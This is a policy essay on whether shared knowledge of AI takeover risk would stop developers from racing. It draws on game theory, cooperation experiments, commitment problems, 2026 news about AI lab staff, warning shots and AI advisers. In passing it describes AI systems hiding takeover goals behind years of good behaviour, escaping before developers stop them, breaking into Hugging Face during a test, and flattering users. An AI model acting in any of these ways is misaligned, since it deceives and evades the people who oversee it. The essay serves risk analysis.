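Suppose each developer chooses whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 60, in arbitrary units. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, which leaves both with −100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 100 and the loser 10. A lone racer always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance. The expected results are:

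- 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 100 − 200*p* for a lone racer;
- 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p* for a developer that holds back while the other races;
- 55(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 55 − 155*p* for each developer if both race.

| A developer's choice | The other's choice | Result if *p* = 0.1 | Result if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Race | Hold back | 80 | 40 |
| Hold back | Race | −1 | −23 |
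| Race | Race | 39.5 | 8.5 |

At *p* = 0.1, racing is better for each developer whatever the other does. Both therefore race and expect 39.5, although both would prefer the 60 they could get if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer has misjudged the risk, so telling them more about it wouldn't help.

Once the risk *p* is above 0.2, a developer that races alone expects less than the 60 it would get from mutual restraint, so neither developer gains by breaking an agreement to hold back. But if one developer races, the other still does better by racing too, because 55 − 155*p* is greater than 10 − 110*p* whenever *p* is below 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable. If the true risk is 0.3 and both developers believe it is 0.1, correcting their beliefs makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

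Their choice then depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back. At *p* = 0.3, a developer does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is at least 61% likely to do the same, and at *p* = 0.5 that threshold falls to 27%. If each expects the other to race, both will race, and both will have been right. A resulting catastrophe would not be an unforced error in Finnveden's sense, because nobody believed anything false.

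Informing only one developer does not prevent a race in this game. If the other still believes the risk is 0.1, it will race, and the informed developer then does better by racing too. Even if both know the true risk, each may expect the other to race unless that risk is common knowledge.

The game assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If each racer had its own independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, then once *p* passed about 0.29, each developer would do best to hold back whatever the other did. Correcting developers' estimate of *p* from 0.1 to 0.3 would then be enough to stop the race. Whether shared knowledge of the danger stops a race therefore depends heavily on whether developers think they make the race more dangerous by joining it, or think it would be just as dangerous without them.

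### Experiments on avoiding a shared loss

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how people behave when they can avoid a catastrophe only by cooperating. They put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on chips. A student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15 from a separate fund. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, knowing the pledges were not binding.

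Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold, which was 150, and the size of the loss reached the threshold. So did all ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Of the 20 groups in this position, 16 bought so few chips that they were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of suffering it. On average, the 20 groups had proposed and pledged more than the others, but they bought only about half as many chips.

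The difference comes from the students' incentives. If the threshold is 150 and a student expects the others to buy 135 chips between them, buying the last 15 costs that student €6 and avoids a €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for the chip and gains €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 payment. The group as a whole gains €2, so the students are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

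If the possible thresholds cover a range of *w* chips, an expensive chip within the range is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That is more than €1 only if *w* is less than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 100 students for each range:

| Threshold | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
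|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Results for the known threshold and for the widest range match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 did not help any group avoid the loss, but narrowing it to 10 made a large difference. Research that halves the uncertainty about a danger might therefore not change how people act if too much uncertainty remains.

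In real life, better information would probably arrive after people had started to respond. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell gave 240 people $40 each and had them play a ten-round game in groups of six. Players would lose 90% of their remaining money unless their group paid enough into a common fund. Some groups knew from the start that they needed $120. The rest knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240, and some of these learned a narrower range halfway through.

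If success means paying at least $120, nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold succeeded, compared with three of the ten that stayed uncertain. Learning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 hardly helped, as four of ten groups succeeded. Seven of ten succeeded after learning that it was between $108 and $132, but with so few groups, the improvement over the uncertain groups could be due to chance. Only two of these last ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe, which would have taken just $22 from each player.

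In the 2012 experiment, knowing where the danger began mattered much more than knowing exactly how bad it would be. This suggests that tests showing which AI systems are dangerous could do more to encourage restraint than further arguments that a takeover would be terrible. But even the smallest possible loss in the experiment was well worth avoiding, so it can't show what happens when some people doubt that there would be any loss at all, as many do with AI.

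AI developers are more like the students who faced the widest range. Nobody knows what level of ability would make a takeover possible, so each developer can believe that its next model is probably safe. Developers also have a stronger reason to defect, because defecting could give one of them lasting power over the others, whereas a student who bought no chips only saved a few euros. But there are only a few leading developers, and they can talk to each other as often as they like.

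### Promises that rivals can't rely on

Talking should help a great deal if each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) finds it implausible that a few states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem. The results from the students who knew the threshold largely support his view. If he is right, convincing two developers that the risk is 30% might almost be enough to stop the race between them. But his own explanation of war is about harder cases, in which one side would gain by breaking its promise.

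Fearon starts from the fact that war is costly, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each country 10. The stronger country expects 50 from a war and the weaker one 30, so both would do better with any division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a deal.

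One reason shared knowledge of the danger may not be enough is that leaders have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well their army could fight. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, rivals may not believe an AI company that says it has slowed down, and to prove it, the company might have to reveal how it trains its models.

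The other reason is that the two sides can't make binding promises, which can cause a war even if they know everything about each other. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

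The same thing happens in the territorial dispute if attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose the stronger country would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first but only 0.4 if the other country did. With the same costs of war, the stronger country would attack unless it received at least 60, and the other would attack unless it received at least 50. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

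Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been enough to cause a war by itself, and he thinks expected changes in power have mattered more. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 a year. One has an even chance of winning it in a war now, but will have only a 10% chance from next year because its rival is growing stronger. Over ten years, fighting now is worth 500 to it on average, minus the costs of the war. If it keeps the peace, even a rival that gave it all 100 this year could limit it to about 10 a year after that, for a total of about 190. The declining country therefore does better by fighting unless the war would cost it more than about 310. The rival would be willing to promise it a larger share in later years, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

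In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to commit to taking only the islands may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

Superintelligence could shift power far more than a few islands would, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems especially add to the risk that a state will attack a rival that is close to building it. Companies also have difficulty making binding promises, since one with superintelligence might be able to ignore any contract it had signed earlier. If a winner in the hold-or-race game could bind itself to give the loser 45, each would end up with 55 unless there was a catastrophe. Racing would then bring 39.5 at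 *p* = 0.1, compared with 60 for holding back, so there would be no reason to race even if nobody changed their mind about the danger. Powell (2006) argues more generally that when rivals fight over something they seem unable to divide, the real obstacle is commitment.

### People who know the risk and continue

After the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, their companies went on building more powerful models. This is weaker evidence than it seems that shared knowledge of the danger is not enough, because someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign the statement sincerely and would still race in the game.

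In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Marks said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

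Both men were responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, both companies raced even though one understood the danger better than the other. But this is one person's impression, and a better understanding could make a company more careful even if it doesn't stop.

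Critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful or to invite rules that suit them. That is harder to believe of Coxon, who, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), gave up his shares to leave.

Some leaders have also called for restraint while their companies kept developing more powerful AI. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky. He favoured voluntary steps to slow down and rules that would bind every company. Within days, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A sincere player in the hold-or-race game at *p* = 0.1 would behave in this seemingly hypocritical way, because each developer wants a rule that stops everyone and races until there is one. A company that only wanted to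 appear responsible would do the same, so OpenAI's conduct can't show whether it is sincere.

Money is another reason to continue. When Coxon resigned, both companies were preparing to go public, and Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion.

Anthropic gives a non-financial reason for developing AI despite the danger. In a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-focused developers to lead than to leave the lead to others.

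A company that thinks it is more careful than its rival could be right that joining the race would reduce the risk. Suppose a reckless company on its own would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a careful one would have a 10% chance. If the careful company joins the race and wins half the time, the overall risk falls from 30% to 20%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry, adding ten percentage points to the risk from each, the overall risk is back at 30%. The case for joining also depends on the company being as careful as it thinks it is, and every company has an incentive to believe it is careful.

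*Use its voice to make people take AI risk more seriously* doubts that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier. The company could stay slightly behind its rivals and compete on how pleasant its products are to use, since a model that is 25% worse might not be much less profitable. The essay also argues that if Anthropic can't survive without pushing the frontier, closing it would probably reduce the risk overall, because a slower race would be worth more than the lost safety research. These claims are guesses, as are the figures in the example above, and nobody has measured how much a careful competitor speeds up the others.

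In October, Bengio (2026) appealed directly to staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He acknowledges real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he rejects the argument that one company or country must build advanced AI before the others, because he thinks none of them is prepared to do so safely. He says that Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own, but that they do not act as if they believe they have a choice. Bengio was recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, so he had an interest in persuading people to move.

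Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says many safety researchers feel that if they quit, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm. Whether leaving helps probably depends on how many leave. A company can replace one worried researcher but would have more trouble replacing half a department. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. If they could agree to leave together unless their companies supported such tools, they would have much more influence than people who resign one at a time.

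These cases show that some people continue even when they think the danger is large, but not how common this is. People who found the risk unacceptable may never have joined an AI company, or may have left quietly. Bengio's history also gives Finnveden some support, because a more accurate belief changed what Bengio did, though not what the companies did. Bengio says that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and that after ChatGPT came out he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks.

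### Disagreements over facts and over values

When two people disagree about whether to slow down AI, asking what each would do at a given level of risk can help show why. If both would slow down at a 30% risk and continue at 3%, they disagree about the facts, and better evidence could lead them to agree. If one would still continue at 30%, they disagree about values.

In the hold-or-race game, *p* is a factual matter, but the −100 for a catastrophe is largely a value judgement, which implies that a catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. Someone who gives more weight to other people's lives, or to future generations, might put it at −1,000. Racing alone would then be worse than keeping a mutual agreement whenever *p* was above about 3.6%, instead of 20%. Two executives who both accept Hubinger's minimum of 10% as the risk of racing could therefore disagree about whether to break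 such an agreement, and no forecast would settle it. Mutual racing would be stable even at −1,000, because a developer that held back alone would face the same risk of catastrophe and have less chance of winning.

The claim "if we stop, our rivals won't" is factual, but believing it can make it true, since the rivals may be racing only because they believe the same about us. Each side's past behaviour would then confirm the other's pessimism without showing what either would do under an agreement.

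People can also keep disagreeing over values even when they reason much better. One commenter on *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* asks why better tools would not produce a few factions that are peaceful and well coordinated internally but hostile to one another, each mistaken about something important. The essay itself lists irreconcilable differences in values as one difficulty for its plan. People can still compromise over values, for instance by voting or compensating those who lose out, but they need some assurance that everyone will keep to the compromise.

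### Knowing whether a rival is keeping its word

The best reply to this is that trust depends partly on knowledge. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could monitor whether parties comply with an agreement. It also describes tools that would let one party check another for a specific threat, such as a dangerous weapon, without seeing everything else. An inspector might use a similar tool to confirm, without learning a company's trade secrets, that it isn't training a forbidden model. That would ease the problem Japan had in 1904, when it couldn't prove a claim without revealing the details behind it.

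Verification can change the result of the hold-or-race game even at *p* = 0.1. Suppose two developers have agreed to hold back, and one secretly starts to race. With probability *d*, the other notices early enough to join on equal terms. The cheat expects 39.5 if the other notices and 80 if not, or 80 − 40.5*d* on average. If *d* is above about 0.49, that is less than the 60 it would get by keeping the agreement. Inspections that catch cheats early enough half the time would make the agreement stable, without any court or fine. Accurate beliefs about what a rival is doing can therefore stabilize an agreement at a level of risk where accurate beliefs about the danger of AI cannot.

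Benton argues that governments and companies are unlikely to find the political will for restraint while outsiders can't see what the most advanced developers are doing. He says a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He left Anthropic for METR partly to show that independent checks are possible. He is optimistic that people can build the technical means to manage the pace of AI progress, but points out that companies that agreed to hold back could currently be prosecuted or sued under competition law, an obstacle governments would have to remove.

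The calculation also assumes that the honest developer can catch up. If AI is speeding up its own development, a lead of a few months may be impossible to close, so the honest developer may discover the cheating too late to recover. Knowing exactly how close a rival is can also make a developer hurry.

Where detection isn't enough, governments can change what developers gain by racing. When a threshold is uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures that give countries other reasons to cooperate, such as the trade penalties in the Montreal Protocol. They also cite the international treaty on oil pollution from ships, whose technical standards for tankers became more valuable to each country as more countries adopted them. For AI, a group of large economies could refuse to buy models from developers that don't accept inspections. The rule would become more effective as more countries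 joined, and it would work even on developers who thought the danger was imaginary.

Atomic weapons show how hard it can be for rival great powers to cooperate against a shared danger. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States offered to place the weapons under international control. Bengio recalls that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first, although both had seen what the bomb could do.

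Some promises would fail even if each side could inspect the other perfectly. Before the First World War, Austria and Germany feared the growth of Russian military power. Fearon argues that even if they could have monitored Russia perfectly, a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been worthless, because once Russia was strong enough, Austria would have had to accept whatever Russia did. An agreement on AI would have the same weakness if it let one side gain a decisive lead and relied on that side to behave well afterwards. To avoid this, the agreement would have to prevent any side from gaining such a lead.

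## Why AI risk might be handled without better societal epistemics

People often stay safe from dangers they don't understand. Few airline passengers can explain how a plane stays up, and few people protected by the Montreal Protocol knew that chlorine destroys ozone. AI risk might also be handled without wide public understanding if engineers solve the technical safety problem, courts and markets correct mistakes, or an accident frightens people into acting. Voters might also demand the right rules for reasons unrelated to AI risk, or AI systems might do the reasoning for everyone.

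### If alignment is easy

Alignment may be easier than pessimists fear, or a few competent teams may solve it and share their method. Other developers would then only need to adopt that method, and they'd have a selfish reason to, because an AI takeover would harm them too. In a discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, one commenter argues that the heads of the leading AI companies would certainly accept a solution to loss of control if it were handed to them "on a silver ...".

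A commenter on another of Dai's essays, *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), thinks powerful people already know about alignment but ignore it because the safest current option, not building the technology, would require them to give up too much. The commenter says that if someone offered them a method that required little sacrifice, they would "magically understand alignment overnight".

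Suppose a catastrophe would cost a developer 100 units and a safety method cuts the risk by 90%. The method is worth 9 units to a developer that estimates the risk at 10%, and 0.9 units to one that estimates it at 1%. Both will adopt the method if it costs 0.5 units, and neither will if it costs 20. Their different estimates lead to different decisions only if the method costs between 0.9 and 9 units.

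Another commenter on Dai's list of problems expects companies to adopt only the parts of alignment research that help them sell products. A method that makes AI obey its owner also does not stop the owner from using it to seize power. And someone has to check that the method works, which is hard if a badly aligned model can pass the same tests as a well aligned one. A few dozen capable people might be enough to do this checking, so the need for it is a reason to want good judgement inside companies and testing organisations more than a wiser public. But Hubinger admits that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that the problem is not easy.

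### Muddling through

Governments rarely understand a problem fully before they act on it. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who has to deal with inflation. The official could rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to removing all public controls. Or they could try to keep prices level, ignore most other values, and compare a few options.

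According to Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, Lindblom thought that officials in practice use a simpler method than full analysis and usually consider only policies that differ slightly from current ones. Full analysis takes too much time for all but the narrowest choices. More than fifty years later, Bendor (2015) judged in *Incrementalism* that this criticism of comprehensive planning had stood up well.

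An official who takes small steps can see what each one does and reverse it if it goes wrong, so foresight matters less. Courts can correct mistakes in a similar way. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot harms minors. They modelled their case on an earlier consumer-protection suit against Meta. These states could act without anyone having predicted in 2022 how chatbots would affect teenagers. Insurance could spread such lessons further. An insurer that had paid for damage by one company's AI agents might charge other companies more until they isolated their own agents, and those companies would become safer without studying the incident.

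Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to pay at most 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, which is a fiftieth of the expected damage. After an AI takeover, there might also be no court to make the company pay.

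Trial and error and Collingridge's preference for reversible choices both fail if the first serious error is final, and AI might give little warning of such an error. A system with the goal of taking over would have a reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it was safe. Lindblom's official would also be poorly placed to see this coming, because someone who compares only small changes to current policy tends to leave out the outcomes least like the present.

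*Stop AI Now* says that many people in AI safety favour something like trial and error. They would keep building more powerful AI, and enjoy the benefits, until it is clearer that the danger is too great. The essay rejects this approach partly because the heads of AI companies may be unable to stop at the critical moment. Several already say they would like to slow down but can't, and a dangerous system might escape before they decide to stop.

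Most harms from AI will probably be survivable ones, such as fraud, bad medical advice and ordinary cyberattacks. If courts and regulators can deal with these as they arise, governments need careful forecasts only for the few mistakes that nobody could undo.

### Warning shots and focusing events

A serious accident could persuade people that AI is dangerous even if they never followed the arguments. Political scientists call a disaster that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event." Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea, applies the term to events that are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or show that harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

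Some accidents have changed the law quickly. According to *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997), the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989 ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and people were already bitterly divided over nuclear power.

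Many disasters don't change policy, and researchers can't predict which ones will. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that school shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Governments are more likely to act after several similar events, including ones in neighbouring places, than after a single one, and even then they have only a short time before attention moves on. A new law doesn't prove that anyone has learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes.

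Needing several incidents before acting is dangerous if one of them could be a catastrophe. If each serious AI incident has a 10% chance of being a catastrophe and is otherwise a survivable warning, the chance that at least *k* warnings come first is 0.9^*k*, which is 90% for one warning, 59% for five and 35% for ten. A society that acts after one incident is therefore much safer than one that needs five. People who already understand the danger can probably learn more from the first incident, so better epistemics would help even here.

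A slow crisis may not produce this kind of shock. DeLeo and colleagues compared the number of cases in several epidemics with mentions of the diseases in The New York Times and the Congressional Record between 1995 and 2020. Covid-19 drew a great deal of attention, but they concluded that it was not a focusing event, because it built up over time and experts had expected something like it. It also hadn't yet led to lessons that would help with similar threats. If people lose control of AI gradually, by handing over one decision after another, there may be no single event that makes everyone notice.

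The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a warning shot, but like the Three Mile Island accident, it killed nobody, and it left no visible damage to photograph, as the Exxon Valdez oil spill did. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since said he supports a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has also ordered a report on AI risk and work on a system for reporting incidents. It is hard to say how much of this happened because of the break-in.

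A warning shot can replace much of the second link in the response chain, agreeing that the danger is real, but people still have to decide what to do, and shock is a poor guide to that. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare on Birkland's research show that witnesses in Congress talked mostly about disaster relief when discussing a specific earthquake, and mostly about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards when no particular earthquake was under discussion. A frightening AI incident might similarly lead Congress to compensate the victims and do little about the risks from the next system. Someone needs to have worked out a better response beforehand, when few people are interested.

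### The right rules for other reasons

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of the US Congress by wide margins. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses from AI, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January.

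Few voters ranked AI as their most important issue, but it fed into broader worries about corruption, jobs and bills (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). The Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key contested House races, focusing particularly on tax breaks for data centre developers. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning about extinction from AI.

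The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. The journalist Shakeel Hashim thinks AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before. He expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. If Democrats end up with 56 Senate seats, they will need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump would have to sign the bill. Hashim thinks the scale of the Republicans' defeat makes it easier to get both the votes and the signature, though he wrote this the morning after the election and admits nothing is certain with Trump.

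If he is right, politicians could pass a law that reduces the risk of takeover with the support of people who have never thought about takeover. How much it would reduce the risk depends on which rules they choose. Democrats disagree about this, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe factions that want quite different things:

| Possible rule | Likely appeal to voters | Probable effect on takeover risk |
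|---|---|---|
| Limits on addictive features | Protects children | Almost none |
| Taxes and protections for workers | Protects incomes | Small |
| Bans on new data centres | Keeps bills down | Slows AI for a while |
| Independent audits, or approval of powerful models | Restrains AI companies | Possibly large, depending on the tests |

Data centre bans are the best example of a rule that might help by accident. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. If capacity would otherwise have doubled in a year, losing 45% of that growth would mean it rose by only 55%, and at that rate doubling would take about 19 months. The extra time would be useful if the danger grew with computing power, but companies could build elsewhere or get more out of the chips they have. Officials who banned data centres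 to keep electricity bills down would have no reason to prevent either.

A less obvious weakness of testing rules is that they may not cover models used only inside a company, and a takeover could start with one of those. People who worry about children or jobs are mainly concerned with products that companies sell, so they will ask for checks before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and an intelligence explosion might happen inside a company months before customers saw the result. A law that covered only released models would miss both. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to question companies about testing before release and monitoring after deployment, which is a start but still leaves out internal use.

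The people who draft an AI law need to understand the risk of takeover, even if the voters who support the law don't. A few informed staff might be enough, provided their bosses listen. One Democratic insider told Irwin and colleagues that the party had no plan and was "just various tribes warring in the dark". Even so, a weak law could be valuable if it gave an agency the power to inspect models and the agency later learned what to look for.

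### AI systems as advisers

AI might do most of the reasoning. Leaders may come to rely on it for analysis and forecasts. If its reasoning is sound and honest, it should recognise that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous and advise against one. People who know little about alignment might still take this advice. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Dai similarly argues that AI systems might realise they aren't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to improve themselves safely, and then help people arrange a pause. He warns that this approach could backfire if the systems are misaligned.

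Supporters of the idea point out several ways it could fail:

- Developers could train models not to express concerns about AI development, which would be bad for business.
- A model might tell users what they want to hear. A good doctor looks after patients' health even when they would prefer different advice, and also has duties to the public.
- Different models might give different advice, so that some groups would hold back while others raced ahead.

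If AI models disagree, developers who would each stop if the others did could end up in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier hold-or-race game, at a 30% risk, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is at least 61% likely to do the same. Mutual restraint can therefore work if each developer knows there is a 70% chance that the other's AI adviser will persuade it to stop, but if that chance is 50%, even a developer that believed its own adviser would race.

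Dai's main objection is that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get. Developers can train models on millions of problems where a computer can immediately check a proof or run a program, but no one can check a 20-year strategy or a philosophical argument that way. He complains that he still can't give an AI system a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy verdict on its conclusions. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, AI may be able to build its successors well before its advice on whether to build them is trustworthy.

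The evidence is mixed. Fable 5 did only slightly better than guessing when it judged safety proposals in the TASTE experiment, which supports Dai. But AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions. The answers to those questions take months to arrive, which is slower than running a program but much faster than finding out whether a plan for superintelligence was wise.

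Training AI to reason well with little feedback could also make it more capable in general, and so bring dangerous systems sooner. Supporters of AI advisers suggest putting much of the effort into structures around the models, such as formal debates and shared, checkable records of evidence. These would improve the advice with less risk of making each model more powerful.

People might still ignore good advice from AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI that can build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control, and the company continues to hand more of its development work to AI. Its leaders have heard this warning from people and may not act differently when they hear it from a model. An AI adviser would help most if rivals trusted it more than they trust each other. Such trust would itself be a large improvement in societal epistemics, because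 people would still have to judge which systems deserved it, even if the AI did much of the analysis.

### Problems that leaders can't see

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't deploy an AI system until someone had solved it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy the system without noticing the problem.

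Dai concludes from this that work on legible problems can do harm, and that explaining an illegible problem is almost as good as solving it. Suppose a legible problem will take five years to solve and an illegible one eight. Leaders will deploy the system after five years, with the illegible problem unsolved. If more researchers join the work on the legible problem and solve it in three years, leaders will deploy the system two years sooner, leaving even less time to solve the illegible one. But if someone makes the illegible problem clear to the leaders, they will wait the full eight years.

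Several readers doubt that leaders would delay deployment even over problems they understand. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If these readers are right, making problems legible will achieve less than Dai hopes, but solving legible problems will also do less to speed up deployment. Dai mentions another reply, which he attributes to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve today's legible problems to learn how to tackle the harder ones.

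*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists problems that Dai thinks most decision-makers overlook. For example, AI might give people so much power that it corrupts their values, or manipulate them without anyone intending it. AI systems that are good at engineering but bad at philosophy could also lead people into enormous moral mistakes. One commenter argues that the longer a problem goes without a clear explanation of how it would lead to catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. That is reasonable, but the lack of an explanation is weaker evidence when few people have studied the problem.

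Most of the other protections would not work against such problems. Courts require a victim who can show harm, and a focusing event requires an obvious disaster. Voters are unlikely to choose a candidate based on concerns about AI's philosophical ability. An alignment method that makes AI obey people would still let those people misuse their new power. AI advisers are the main exception, and Dai hopes they might understand these problems even if most people never do. He also suggests telling leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't treat a lack of known problems as proof of safety.

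### What "not necessary" means

Nobody knows whether alignment is easy or how much warning people will get, so the value of better societal epistemics has to be averaged over worlds where things would go well without it and worlds where they wouldn't. Suppose an easy technical solution, trial and error, a warning shot, an election and AI advisers each have an independent 20% chance of being enough to prevent a catastrophe. The chance that at least one is enough, making better epistemics unnecessary, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If better epistemics would prevent a third of the remaining catastrophes, it would still reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 11 percentage points.

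The protections also tend to fail together. If an intelligence explosion happens suddenly and in secret, courts, voters and the victims of small accidents will have no time to respond. That leaves only the technical solution and the AI advisers, and the chance that at least one of them is enough is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Better epistemics is most likely to be necessary in this case, because people would have to act on a forecast before anything had visibly gone wrong. If AI develops more slowly, a society might survive without better epistemics but would make more serious mistakes, such as passing a law that requires testing only for the models companies sell.

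## Whose understanding matters most: decision-makers or the public

Anyone who wants to improve a society's understanding of AI has to decide whose understanding to improve first. They can focus on everyone's understanding, which Forethought calls raising the floor, or on that of the clearest thinkers, which it calls raising the ceiling.

The people who think most clearly about AI often don't make the decisions about it. A security researcher may understand a model's weaknesses thoroughly but have no say over its release, while the official who does have a say may know little more than the average voter. Improving the thinking of the clearest thinkers therefore helps only if decision-makers listen to them.

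### The case for informing decision-makers

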